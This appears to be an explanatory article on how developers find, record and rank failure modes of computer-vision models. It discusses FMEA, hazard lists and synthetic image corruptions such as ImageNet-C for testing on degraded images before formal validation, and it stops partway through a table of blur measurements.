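# Recording the known failure modes of computer-vision models and testing them on degraded data before formal validation

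## What failure modes and degraded data are

A computer-vision model is a program that takes an image, or a series of images, and returns a label, a position, an outline, or a score for how likely something is to be present. Radiologists use such models to look for fractures, and automated cars use them to find pedestrians. Developers mostly train and measure these models on clean, well-exposed pictures, but the pictures the models receive in use are often worse. Developers can therefore look for the conditions under which a model fails, record them, and test the model on poor images while there is still time to change it. Formal validation, which comes later, is the planned test of the finished, frozen model and supports the claim that the model is fit for its intended use.

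### Errors, failure modes and edge cases

An error is a single wrong output, such as a melanoma detector flagging one harmless mole. Every detector makes some errors, so a developer can learn little from just one. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, reserve the term *failure mode* for errors with a pattern, and define it as "the tendency to malfunction in the presence of certain conditions". If the detector repeatedly flags harmless moles when there is ink on the skin, that is a failure mode, and the ink is its triggering condition. A developer who knows the triggering condition can collect more images that show it, retrain the model, or tell users to keep ink out of the picture.

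Liu and colleagues use "error" more broadly. They include correct outputs that the model reached in a plainly flawed way, because the same flaw will probably produce wrong outputs later. The reasoning is sound, but it seems cleaner to treat such cases as early evidence of a failure mode and keep "error" for wrong outputs, since only those belong in an error rate.

An edge case is a rare or extreme input that still falls within the model's intended use, such as a mole under a tattoo, whether or not the model handles it well. The British standards body BSI has moved towards this definition in its vocabulary for automated vehicles. In January 2020 it tied the term to conditions that challenge the system's capabilities. The current entry, BSI's *edge case* (2022), defines an edge case as a rare but plausible value of one independent parameter in a scenario, and a *corner case* as a combination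 of such values. Very dense fog would be an edge case, and very dense fog together with an overturned lorry would be a corner case. Failure modes can also involve common inputs, such as ink around a mole in a clinic that routinely marks lesions before surgery.

### From pixels to a score

An image reaches the model as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three per pixel for a colour picture. Convolutional neural networks are a common design for processing that grid. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* that a layer of such a network slides a small filter over the image and picks out low-level patterns such as edges.

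A filter in the network might be three pixels wide and three high, with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's values by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. On an even patch of skin, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Where the brightness jumps from 10 on the left to 200 on the right, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. Blur spreads the same jump over more pixels, so the filter might cover only the part of the rise from 70 to 140. The sum then drops to 210, and smaller values pass through all the later layers. Those layers combine the sums into textures and shapes, pooling layers shrink the grid, and the last layer turns the result into a score, typically between 0 and 1.

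Training sets the filter values by adjusting them, over many labelled images, until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. This does not guarantee sensible behaviour on images unlike the training images. Liu and colleagues explain that a model generally works well when it interpolates within the range of its training data and poorly when it extrapolates beyond it, and that its outputs grow less predictable the further an input lies from that range. For medical images, the limits of the range are hard to define, and a difference too subtle for a person to notice can cause a severe failure.

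How hard an image is for people is a poor guide to whether a model will fail on it. According to the same authors, 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, for instance because the reader did not search the whole image. A model processes the whole image every time, but a fracture detector can still miss an extremely obvious fracture.

Overall accuracy can also hide a failure mode, an effect researchers call hidden stratification. Suppose a model is right on 95% of ordinary images and 50% of images with glare. If one image in twenty has glare, overall accuracy is still about 93%, and the failure appears only when someone measures accuracy on the glare images as a separate group, or slice.

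Training also does not favor the lesion over anything else in the frame. If an incidental feature is correlated with the right label in the training images, using it lowers the training error just as well. Surgical skin markings are the standard example.

### Measuring a failure: ink on the skin

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) concerns a melanoma detector that had learned from more than 120,000 images and already had approval as a medical device in Europe. The investigators photographed the same 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 harmless nevi, or moles) with and without marks from a violet surgical pen, so that the lesions themselves stayed constant. They then cropped the marks out of the pictures by hand. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

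| | Unmarked | Marked | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged (true positives) | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| Melanomas missed (false negatives) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nevi flagged (false positives) | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| Nevi passed (true negatives) | 90 | 49 | 104 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. On unmarked skin, the model's sensitivity was 95.7% (22 of 23) and its specificity was 84.1% (90 of 107). When the skin was marked with ink, specificity fell to 45.8%, and 58 of the 81 lesions the model flagged were harmless.

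Both figures depend on the *operating point*, the threshold score above which an output counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more melanomas but also raises more false alarms. To describe a model without fixing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and researchers report the area under it (AUC). The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen nevus, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

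In the ink study, the AUC fell only modestly, from 0.969 to 0.922, even though false alarms more than tripled. The ink pushed the scores up, so many nevi now lay above the threshold, but melanomas still mostly ranked above nevi. Sensitivity rose to 100% because of the higher scores, not because the detector had become better at telling melanomas from nevi. Someone who checked only AUC and sensitivity could easily have missed this failure mode.

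The investigators suggest, as a possible explanation, that markings were common in the melanoma images used for training. Heat maps, which show the image regions that most influence a score, linked the blue marks to the false positives. Specificity on the cropped images reached 97.2%, well above the 84.1% for skin that had never been marked, so cropping must have helped in some way besides removing the marks. Because there were only 23 melanomas, classifying one differently changes sensitivity by over four percentage points.

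### From the scene to the model

Degraded data are images or records that have lost information or gained noise between the scene and the model. Pen marks are not degradation in this sense, because they leave the image sharp and complete. Each step along the way can cause a different kind of damage. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) divides the route into four stages: the environment, the sensor and its optics, image processing and compression, and the image's transfer through the system.

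Suppose a family doctor takes three photographs of a mole and sends them to a clinic that runs a melanoma detector. The room is dim, a hair lies across the mole, and the patient moves during the exposure. The lens is slightly out of focus, and the sensor adds noise in the low light. The camera's software smooths away the noise and some of the skin's fine texture, gets the colour balance wrong, and compresses the files, which can leave blocky patterns. Another program crops each picture and shrinks it to the fixed size the model accepts. A tight crop may cut off the mole's border, and shrinking can erase a structure only a few pixels wide. One of the three photographs is lost in transmission, as frames of a video might be.

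The accompanying record can also be missing or wrong. A wrong age or body site changes the model's score if the model takes that field as an input. A wrong diagnosis in the reference data does not change the score, but it makes a correct output count as an error or an incorrect output count as correct.

Becker and colleagues classify each degradation by the stage that causes it and by its visible effect, such as noise, blur or bad exposure, because similar-looking damage can have different origins. Defocus blur depends on aperture and depth, motion blur depends on movement and shutter timing, and blur from smoothing software is often uniform across the frame. A detector that works on images with one kind of artificial blur may still fail on another kind, so "fails on blurred images" is an incomplete description of a failure mode. The doctor's photograph shows a limit of this scheme, which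 assigns each degradation one dominant cause and does not try to model every combination, even though a real picture can easily have four or five degradations at once.

Degraded data and edge cases overlap but are not the same. An image slightly blurred by a hand-held camera is degraded but too common to be an edge case, while a flawless photograph of a very rare tumour is an edge case.

### Data sets and the two meanings of "validation"

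Developers usually divide their labelled images into three sets. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) gives Ripley's 1996 definitions of these sets. The *training set* is for fitting the model's parameters, including the filter values described above. The *validation set* is for tuning the model, for example choosing how many units a layer should have. The *test set* is only for assessing a fully specified model.

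In medicine and regulated engineering, however, "validation" refers roughly to the role Ripley gave the test set. The best-known example of this conflict is a 2016 medical journal paper by Gulshan and colleagues on a detector of diabetic eye disease, which called its second and third sets the "tuning set" and the "validation set". A later team that reproduced the work called the corresponding sets the "validation set" and the "test set". "The failure appeared on the validation set" would therefore mean a failure in the final assessment in the first paper, but a useful early discovery in the second. Walston and colleagues recommend that authors define their terms in every paper, and accept "tuning set" as an alternative name for the middle set. "Tuning set" is safer because it has only one meaning.

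In draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI, FDA (2025) asks manufacturers not to use "validation" for training or tuning. The agency uses the word to mean confirming, with objective evidence, that a product can consistently meet the requirements for a specific intended use. That definition comes from an older version of the federal device rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 820.3* now takes its definitions from two international standards, ISO 13485 and ISO 9000, but tuning a model is still different from confirming that a finished product works.

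Development testing belongs with tuning rather than formal validation. FDA uses "development" for training, tuning and the evaluation that accompanies tuning, which AI developers often call internal testing. It reserves "test data" for the later confirmation. A team trains a model, tunes it, tries it on difficult and degraded inputs, and returns to training as needed. It then freezes the model and begins formal validation on data it has kept separate. If the team changes the model in response to a batch of blurred images, those images become development data, whatever they are labeled, because they have influenced the model.

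### Where testing can start

Practitioners start from four different places. Some start with hazards. They list what could go wrong in the intended use and how much harm it would do, as Liu and colleagues do with a method borrowed from engineering, and then test for the worst items. Others start with standard synthetic corruptions, in which an algorithm adds noise, blur or fog to clean images at graded levels of severity. A team with access to real clinics or vehicles can start with images that degraded in actual use, with whatever mixture of faults they contain. A team can also start with the model's errors, sorting the false positives and false negatives to find conditions that some of them share.

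## Starting from hazards: listing what could go wrong before testing

No team can test a model on every image it might receive. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues calculate in *CV-HAZOP* (2015) that the number of possible grey images of only 640 by 480 pixels has more than 739,000 digits. Teams therefore have to choose their tests, and the case for choosing them by harm is that some errors have far worse consequences than others, while an accuracy figure counts them all equally. If a fracture detector misses a broken hip, the patient may go home and try to walk on it, whereas a false alarm may only require a doctor to look again.

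Liu and colleagues describe a model for detecting pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one. A chest drain is a treatment for pneumothorax, so the model did best on patients whose doctors already knew about the problem. A missed pneumothorax would do the most harm to patients without a drain. A team that starts by asking whom a miss would harm will identify this group, and can label their images before testing the model.

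A list of hazards can also include conditions that appear in none of the available images. A review of the model's errors cannot reveal these conditions, because the model has not been run on images that show them.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

The usual method for listing what could go wrong is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers developed it for military and industrial systems, and hospitals later adopted it (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026, *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*).

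The team starts by mapping the task, from taking the picture to acting on the result. For the clinic described earlier, which runs a melanoma detector on a family doctor's photographs, the steps would be taking the photograph, sending it, cropping it, running the model, reading the score and deciding on a biopsy. The map needs to extend past the model. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* reports an FMEA of software for outlining structures on scans and planning radiotherapy. It produced 290 possible failures, and the largest group concerned the steps in which staff edit, review and upload the outlines.

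At each step, the team writes down what could fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow from it. It then scores each failure, often from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection. The detection score runs the opposite way to what its name suggests: a 10 means that staff would almost certainly not notice the failure before it did harm. The product of the scores is the risk priority number (RPN), which can run from 1 to 1,000:

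RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Here are three rows for the melanoma detector, with invented scores:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses melanomas in blurred photographs | Patient or camera moves | Treatment starts late | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |
| Flags harmless moles ringed with ink | Clinic marks lesions before photographing them | Needless biopsy | 4 | 6 | 3 | 72 |
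| Misses melanomas when the crop cuts off the border | Cropping program frames the mole too tightly | Treatment starts late | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |

Each row names a condition and an effect, which is most of what the team needs to design a test. The team would test the blurred photographs first, perhaps by photographing the same melanomas with a steady and a moving camera and comparing sensitivity. For the ink, it could repeat the 2019 comparison of marked and unmarked skin. For the crop, it could trim pictures of known melanomas progressively until the score drops below the operating point.

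### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues include FMEA in a longer procedure for auditing medical AI, which they adapted from Raji and colleagues' general AI audit method. They illustrate it with an audit of a hip-fracture detector.

In the first stage, *scoping*, the auditors define what the model is for and what good it should do. They also name any outcome so bad that it must never happen. The hip-fracture detector was meant to find breaks at the top of the thigh bone. Staff would then admit the patient under the orthopaedic team and book more imaging if necessary. The intended benefits included faster admission and surgery.

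In *mapping*, the auditors set out the people and data the audit needs, the known weaknesses of the model and of similar systems, and the clinical pathway before and after the model. They also write the FMEA during this stage. In *artifact collection*, they gather the data sets, the results of earlier evaluations and a diagram of everything that happens to an image before it reaches the model, including any rule that discards poor images. Liu and colleagues give the full training data low priority, because a deep network can make almost no errors on its training images and still perform badly in use.

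In *testing*, the auditors review individual errors, measure performance in subgroups and deliberately change inputs to see what the model does. The FMEA matters most for the subgroup measurements. Hospital records usually contain age and sex, but someone has to look through the X-rays to label the ones that show a chest drain, and the FMEA's ranking helps the auditors decide which of these labels are worth the work. In *reflection*, they compare the results with the intended use and decide what to do. Developers can retrain the model, move the operating point or narrow the intended use. A hospital that cannot change the model can still add human checks, not use it for certain patients or stop using it altogether.

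The hip-fracture auditors scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant a catastrophic failure that could cause injury or death and an extreme loss of trust, while 1 meant no injury and no need to intervene. An occurrence of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months. The auditors left detection out because staff could not easily detect most of the failures in the existing workflow. Nearly every row would therefore have had the same detection score, and multiplying rows by the same number does not change their order.

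### What the risk priority number can rank

Severity scores rank failures, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not twice as bad. Multiplying severity by frequency treats it as twice as bad. On the hip-fracture scales, a catastrophic failure that happens at most once in six months scores 4 × 1 = 4, the same as a minor failure that happens several times a day (1 × 4 = 4). Few people would consider a possible death up to twice a year equivalent to a daily nuisance. The frequency scores also understate how much more often the minor failure happens. Three times a day is almost 550 times in six months, but its frequency score is only four times that of a failure that happens once in that period.

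Liu and colleagues agree that the number does not measure safety, and they warn against using a cut-off to decide which risks are acceptable. Their audit uses it only to rank the risks, so that the team knows what to look at first and has a baseline for later audits. This avoids one misuse of the number, but the ranking also depends on the scale. If failure A has a severity of 4 and an occurrence of 1, and failure B has a severity of 2 and an occurrence of 3, B ranks first, by 6 to 4. If the team had numbered the top severity grade 10 instead of 4, A would rank first, by 10 to 6, even though the team's judgement of both failures was the same.

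In 2019, the car industry introduced a different system called action priority, which uses a look-up table to sort failures into high, medium and low priority. The table gives severity the most weight and detection the least. Rangel and colleagues compared the two systems on 63 possible radiotherapy failures that nine physicists from different cancer centres had scored. The traditional method, which selects the top quarter of RPNs plus anything with a severity of 8 or more, picked out 30 failures. Action priority picked out seven, all of them among the 30.

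The shorter list is easier to act on, but it left out 16 failures with a severity of 8 or 9, including a collision between the machine and the patient. One likely reason is that the comparison used the lowest occurrence score any physicist had given. It seems safer to keep every very severe failure on the list when choosing tests. Before testing, the occurrence score for a model's failure is a guess at what the test would measure. Detection scores are also unreliable, since the physicists disagreed about them more than about the other scores, even after discussion.

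### Guide words for the imaging chain

The results of an FMEA depend on what its participants know. A surgeon can describe the consequences of a missed fracture but may never have thought about reflections inside a lens. CV-HAZOP makes the search for causes more systematic by adapting hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method used in the chemical industry. In HAZOP, experts combine each property of a system with a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than".

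Zendel and colleagues divided the path of visual information into seven parts: light sources, the medium the light crosses, single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. They described these parts by 52 properties and applied 17 guide words to each, which gives 884 combinations. Some combinations meant nothing and others had several meanings, and the final list has 947 entries. These are four of them, slightly simplified:

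| Part and property | Guide word | What happens | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source: intensity | More | The source shines more strongly than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Objects: reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | A mirrored scene passes for a real one |
| Optics: aperture | Where else | Reflections between lenses project the aperture's outline | The outline passes for an object |
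| Electronics: exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Dark areas lose detail |

"Hazard" here means any circumstance that causes a loss of information, whether or not it could harm anyone. The list can therefore supply causes for an FMEA, but a team still has to work out which of them matter in its own application.

To try the list out, six experts applied it to stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates distances by comparing images from two cameras. They judged 289 entries relevant and looked for them in three widely used test sets. KITTI, a set of street scenes, contained 76, or about a quarter, and the other two contained 57 and 34. All three lacked many effects of multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor, so even a perfect score on them would not have shown that an algorithm could handle those effects.

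The experts also outlined the hazards they found, and Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo algorithms on the images. Error rates inside the outlines were between 1.05 and 2.23 times those for the whole image. Boxes of the same size in random places had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas did not explain the difference. However, the study did not test whether experts who marked difficult-looking areas without the list would have done as well. The KITTI results are also weak, because reflections and dark surfaces disturbed the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017) later tested nine algorithms on five data sets and again found that the frames with hazards tended to be the difficult ones.

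### Test images labelled by hazard

Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2018) then built a data set, *WildDash*, around the CV-HAZOP list. They collected dashcam frames from around the world for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class such as road, person or car. They adapted the list's entries to this task and merged them into ten groups, including blur, overexposure, marks on the windscreen and a visible car bonnet. For each of the 141 main test images, they rated every group as absent, low or high.

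The performance measure is *mean intersection over union*. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators assigned to the class by the number that either assigned to it, then averages the results over all classes. A network trained on street images from the Mapillary Vistas data set scored 52.3% on other images from that set and 29.8% on WildDash. Within WildDash, it scored 32.2% on frames without overexposure and 17.0% on frames with severe overexposure, a relative loss of 1 − 17.0/32.2, or 47%. Calculated the same way, the loss was 34% for underexposure and 32% for a visible bonnet.

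The figure for blur was only 8%, and the network did slightly better on severely blurred frames than on sharp ones. Blur is unlikely to have helped. The blurred and sharp frames show different streets and traffic, and with so few images these differences can hide the effect of a hazard or be mistaken for one. Such labels can point to a probable weakness, but a team would need pairs of images that differ only in the hazard to confirm it. More images also help, and *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, 2022) presents a successor with more than 5,000 scenes.

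WildDash also contains 15 *negative* test images, which lie outside the task. They include a black frame with an error message, a close-up of a white wall, an aquarium and an upside-down street. For most of them, the correct response is to mark the output as invalid. Where a sensible label exists, as for the road in the upside-down street, the scoring accepts either that label or "invalid". Of the three networks that Zendel and colleagues tested, the best scored 27.4% on these images and the worst 7.2%. A team that only collected more pictures of traffic would probably never have tested how its network handles images like these.

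### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

Carmakers already had a series of standards, ISO 26262, for electrical and electronic faults. But a car can also cause a crash when nothing is broken, for example because its camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such cases (International Organization for Standardization, 2022). It applies to driving functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms, and notes that these problems are particularly relevant to machine learning.

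ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether the engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. A pedestrian in front of a low sun is an unknown hazardous scenario (Area 3) until someone discovers that the system fails there, when it becomes a known hazardous one. If the engineers improve the camera, or prevent the function from operating in those conditions, the scenario can become known and safe. The remaining area holds harmless scenarios that nobody has examined. The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable.

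An FMEA mostly helps with the known scenarios. The standard has a separate clause for evaluating the unknown ones, and the measures it mentions for safety in general include long-term vehicle tests, simulation and monitoring of cars on the road. It also gives an example that a row-by-row list could easily miss, because it combines several conditions that might each look tolerable when scored separately. A car steers itself on the motorway while a second camera checks that the driver is paying attention. For harm to occur, one condition has to make the car choose a wrong path, another has to stop the second camera from noticing an inattentive driver, and the driver has to be inattentive at that moment.

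ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers the AI component itself, including wrong or inadequate outputs from trained models, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that the risk is acceptable. A draft summary from ISO also lists the quality and completeness of data, and design measures that limit the effects of a failure. The document focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail, so a team still has to design its own image tests. ISO already lists it as due for revision.

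### What nobody imagined

The main objection to all these methods is that a list made in advance can contain only the hazards somebody thought of. Liu and colleagues accept that FMEA has problems with reproducibility and incompleteness, and say its benefit lies in guiding critical thought. In the hip-fracture audit, the auditors discovered the importance of abnormal bones and joints only when they reviewed the model's errors.

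Experts can leave many possible failures off their lists. The Radiation Planning Assistant outlines structures on CT scans and plans radiotherapy. Two expert teams had listed 68 failures for one type of treatment and 290 for the wider system. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, asked people who knew the system to generate more with four language models. The models produced 190 suggestions, and 79 new failures remained after the team removed duplicates and vague or irrelevant ones.

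Most of these were minor, with an average RPN of 36 on the experts' scores. The three with the highest RPNs all concerned human behaviour. The first, with an RPN of 8 × 5 × 9 = 360, was that users skip their own quality checks because they assume the system has already done them. No set of test images would expose that, but two others in the top ten could be tested with images. These were worse outlines for particular ethnic groups and poor plans for patients with unusual anatomy.

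The language models were much less useful for ranking. They gave the same failures an average severity of 7.3, against the experts' 4.1, and an average RPN of 110. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such tools, also lists inconsistent scoring as a weakness and calls for human checks. The study that produced these scores did not include a third expert team for comparison, which might have found just as many new failures. Human judgement also limited the final list. For instance, the team discarded the suggestion that someone might run the system on an unsupported type of scan, such as MRI, because this was outside the workflow. That may be reasonable, since users said the system is good at flagging incompatible inputs, but WildDash includes this kind of case as a negative test.

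*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a form of FMEA that links each failure to its causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that would limit it. This could weaken the objection slightly, because a signal such as a rising share of missing data can alert a team even when nobody listed the cause.

The time these analyses take is a more practical limit. CV-HAZOP took nine experts a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, and the radiotherapy comparison by Rangel and colleagues took about three years of roughly monthly meetings. Waiting for incident reports takes less work, but those arrive only after something has gone wrong, and staff often fail to file them, as *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* points out.

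The objection is correct that a list cannot be the only source of tests, but longer lists would not fully solve the problem. With hindsight, applying the guide word "other than" to the shape of a bone could have put abnormal hips on the list. A team with several hundred such entries would still have needed a reason to spend days labelling that group, and in the hip-fracture audit the model's errors were that reason.

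## Starting from standard synthetic corruptions

WildDash lacked pairs of images that differ only in blur, but a team can make such pairs by blurring sharp frames with an algorithm. The street, the traffic and the correct labels stay the same, so if the network mistakes a pedestrian for a post only in the blurred copy, the blur caused the mistake. Comparing each frame with its own blurred copy also makes a small effect easier to detect than comparing two separate groups of images.

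Synthetic corruptions also take little effort, since nobody has to wait for fog or label new pictures. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) tested a model that recognises diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd on 46,750 degraded images, made without new fieldwork by applying five corruptions at five severities to 1,870 test photographs. A team can repeat exactly the same test after retraining its model, and other teams can run it on theirs. The test can show which kinds of artificial damage a model tolerates, and how much, but it cannot establish how the model will perform on images that degrade in real use.

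### ImageNet-C and corruption error

The best-known set is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures in 1,000 classes. The corruptions belong to four families:

| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise (random variation in the light reaching the sensor), impulse noise (isolated wrong pixels) |
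| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transform (warping), pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption has five severities, so every photograph yields 75 degraded versions. Four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation) are for "validation" in the machine-learning sense of tuning. Developers can adjust a model on those four and keep the other 15 for the test, because a good score on a corruption used in training is weak evidence of how the model will perform on new ones.

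Some corruptions make the task harder than others for every model, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of a baseline model. Let E₁ to E₅ be the model's error rates at the five severities of one corruption, and B₁ to B₅ the baseline's. The *corruption error* (CE) is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + B₄ + B₅)

The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average CE over the 15 corruptions. A value below 1, or below 100 when researchers give it as a percentage, means that the model did better than the baseline. The *relative corruption error* first subtracts the error rates on clean images, E₀ and B₀, and so compares how much accuracy each model lost:

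Relative CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ − 5E₀) / (B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + B₄ + B₅ − 5B₀)

Here are invented error rates, in per cent, for one corruption:

| | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 10 | 12 | 18 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 165 |
| Baseline | 30 | 35 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 255 |

The CE is 165 / 255 = 0.65, and the relative CE is (165 − 50) / (255 − 150) = 1.10. The new model makes about a third fewer errors on the corrupted images, but its accuracy drops slightly more than the baseline's when the images are corrupted. A team choosing between the two models would normally care more about the CE, because users experience all the errors. The relative CE is more useful for checking whether a change made a model more robust or just more accurate in general.

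This distinction affects how to read some recent results on compression, which developers use to fit a network onto a small device. In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) compressed three networks in 15 ways each, such as by removing weights or storing them less precisely. They tested the compressed versions on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to 32-by-32-pixel images. With the uncompressed networks as baselines, 31 of the 45 compressed versions had an mCE of 100 or less.

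The best compressed model was a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with an mCE of 76.7, but its clean accuracy had also risen from 88% to 92.7%, perhaps because this kind of compression includes further training. The worst, at 201.7, was another ResNet-50, whose clean accuracy had fallen to 62.9%. Both scores may mostly reflect general accuracy. Compression can evidently make a model much better or much worse, so a team should run its corruption tests on the version it intends to install.

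Relative CE has its own weakness, which shows up in a comparison of vision-language models. These models classify an image by choosing the label whose written description matches it most closely. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, compared Google's SigLIP and ALIGN with a baseline, OpenAI's CLIP. On recognising emotions in pictures of faces, ALIGN had an mCE of 1.20 but a relative CE of 14.78.

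ALIGN's average accuracy across the seven emotions was 65% on clean images, so it cannot have lost more than 65 points. For its relative CE to average 14.78, CLIP must have lost fewer than 4.5 points on at least one corruption. Dividing ALIGN's loss by such a small number makes the ratio huge. ALIGN's weakness was real, since even slight noise brought it close to guessing, but 14.78 greatly exaggerates the difference in how many faces the two models got wrong.

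Dividing a model's corrupted score by its own clean score can also mislead. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained four small networks on seven sets of medical images, using only 50 images per class. One network, ABMIL, kept 96% of its clean performance under corruption, while another, ZACH-ViT, kept 92%. But ABMIL's clean score was lower on most of the sets. When they ranked the networks by their scores on corrupted images, ZACH-ViT came first, with an average rank of 1.57, and ABMIL third, with 3.14. Reporting both the clean and corrupted scores next to any ratio is safest.

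### Degradation profiles

Corruption error adds up a model's errors at all five severities, so it cannot show where the model begins to fail, but a plot of performance against severity can. In *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms* (2022), Swingler called this curve a *degradation profile* and argued that it is as important to report as performance on clean images.

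The test by Mandal and colleagues illustrates why. Their model was right on 99.57% of the clean photographs, or all but eight. These are the results for the five corruptions:

| Corruption | Mean loss over five severities (points) | Accuracy at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 7.72 | 67.81% |
| Gaussian blur | 9.18 | 64.06% |
| Lower brightness | 33.69 | 23.21% |
| Added noise | 36.20 | 20.16% |
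| Higher brightness | 43.18 | 23.85% |

Nearly all the damage from JPEG compression came at severity 5, where the model lost 32 points of accuracy and got about 600 of the 1,870 photographs wrong. Accuracy stayed above 95% at severities 1 to 4 and averaged 97.9% across them, a loss of under two points. The mean loss over all five levels, 7.72 points, therefore overstates the damage at the first four and greatly understates it at the fifth.

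The model failed much earlier with noise. Its accuracy was 97.11% at severity 2, but fell to 67.33% at severity 3 and 20.16% at severity 5. Higher brightness cut accuracy to 90.21% at severity 1. Developers who wanted at least 95% accuracy could accept JPEG compression up to severity 4 and noise up to severity 2, but not even the mildest increase in brightness. These limits would be more useful than the mean losses to whoever writes the instructions for farmers.

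Mandal and colleagues attribute the pattern to how they collected their images. They photographed the plants under controlled lighting and saved the pictures as JPEG files, so the training data included compression but neither strong noise nor large changes in exposure. They suggest adding varied brightness and noise during training. Accuracy on a clean test set is a poor guide to whether such additions help. In their own experiments, removing the random variations they already applied to the training images raised clean accuracy from 99.04% to 99.20% and cut training time by more than two thirds. They kept the variations anyway because the model is meant for the field. Running the corruption test on models trained with and without the variations would give a first indication of whether keeping them was right.

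Accuracy changes only when the model's first choice changes, so Swingler also plotted the average probability the model assigned to the correct label and the average position of that label in the model's ranking. Suppose blur reduces the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.55. The answer is still right, so the accuracy profile stays flat, but a much smaller further drop could now make it wrong.

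Swingler tested three networks with 14 kinds of degradation at 30 levels each. Small black boxes that altered about 3% of the pixels brought ResNet-50 below 50% accuracy, whereas all three networks stayed at around 80% when the images lost all their colour. He chose the step size for each degradation so that accuracy would be near zero by level 30. This is convenient for comparing networks, but it means that "level 15" reflects how quickly the networks failed and has no fixed relation to what a camera produces. Swingler also took the 590 images from ImageNet's training set and selected only ones that ResNet-50 classified correctly. The results therefore show how quickly the networks fail on images that are probably easy for them.

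### Severity levels that do not match

"Severity 3" has no agreed meaning, even for corruptions with the same name. Becker and colleagues, whose taxonomy sorts degradations by cause and visible effect, measured how strongly three collections of corruptions change an image at each severity level: ImageNet-C's corruptions (including the four extra ones), 24 distortions from image-quality research, and 16 camera and system faults.

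One of their measures is the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), which compares each pixel in the degraded image with the same pixel in the original:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared difference)

The unit is the decibel (dB), and a lower value means a greater change. These are the average results for "Gaussian blur" in two of the collections:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
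| ImageNet-C version | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Image-quality version | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |

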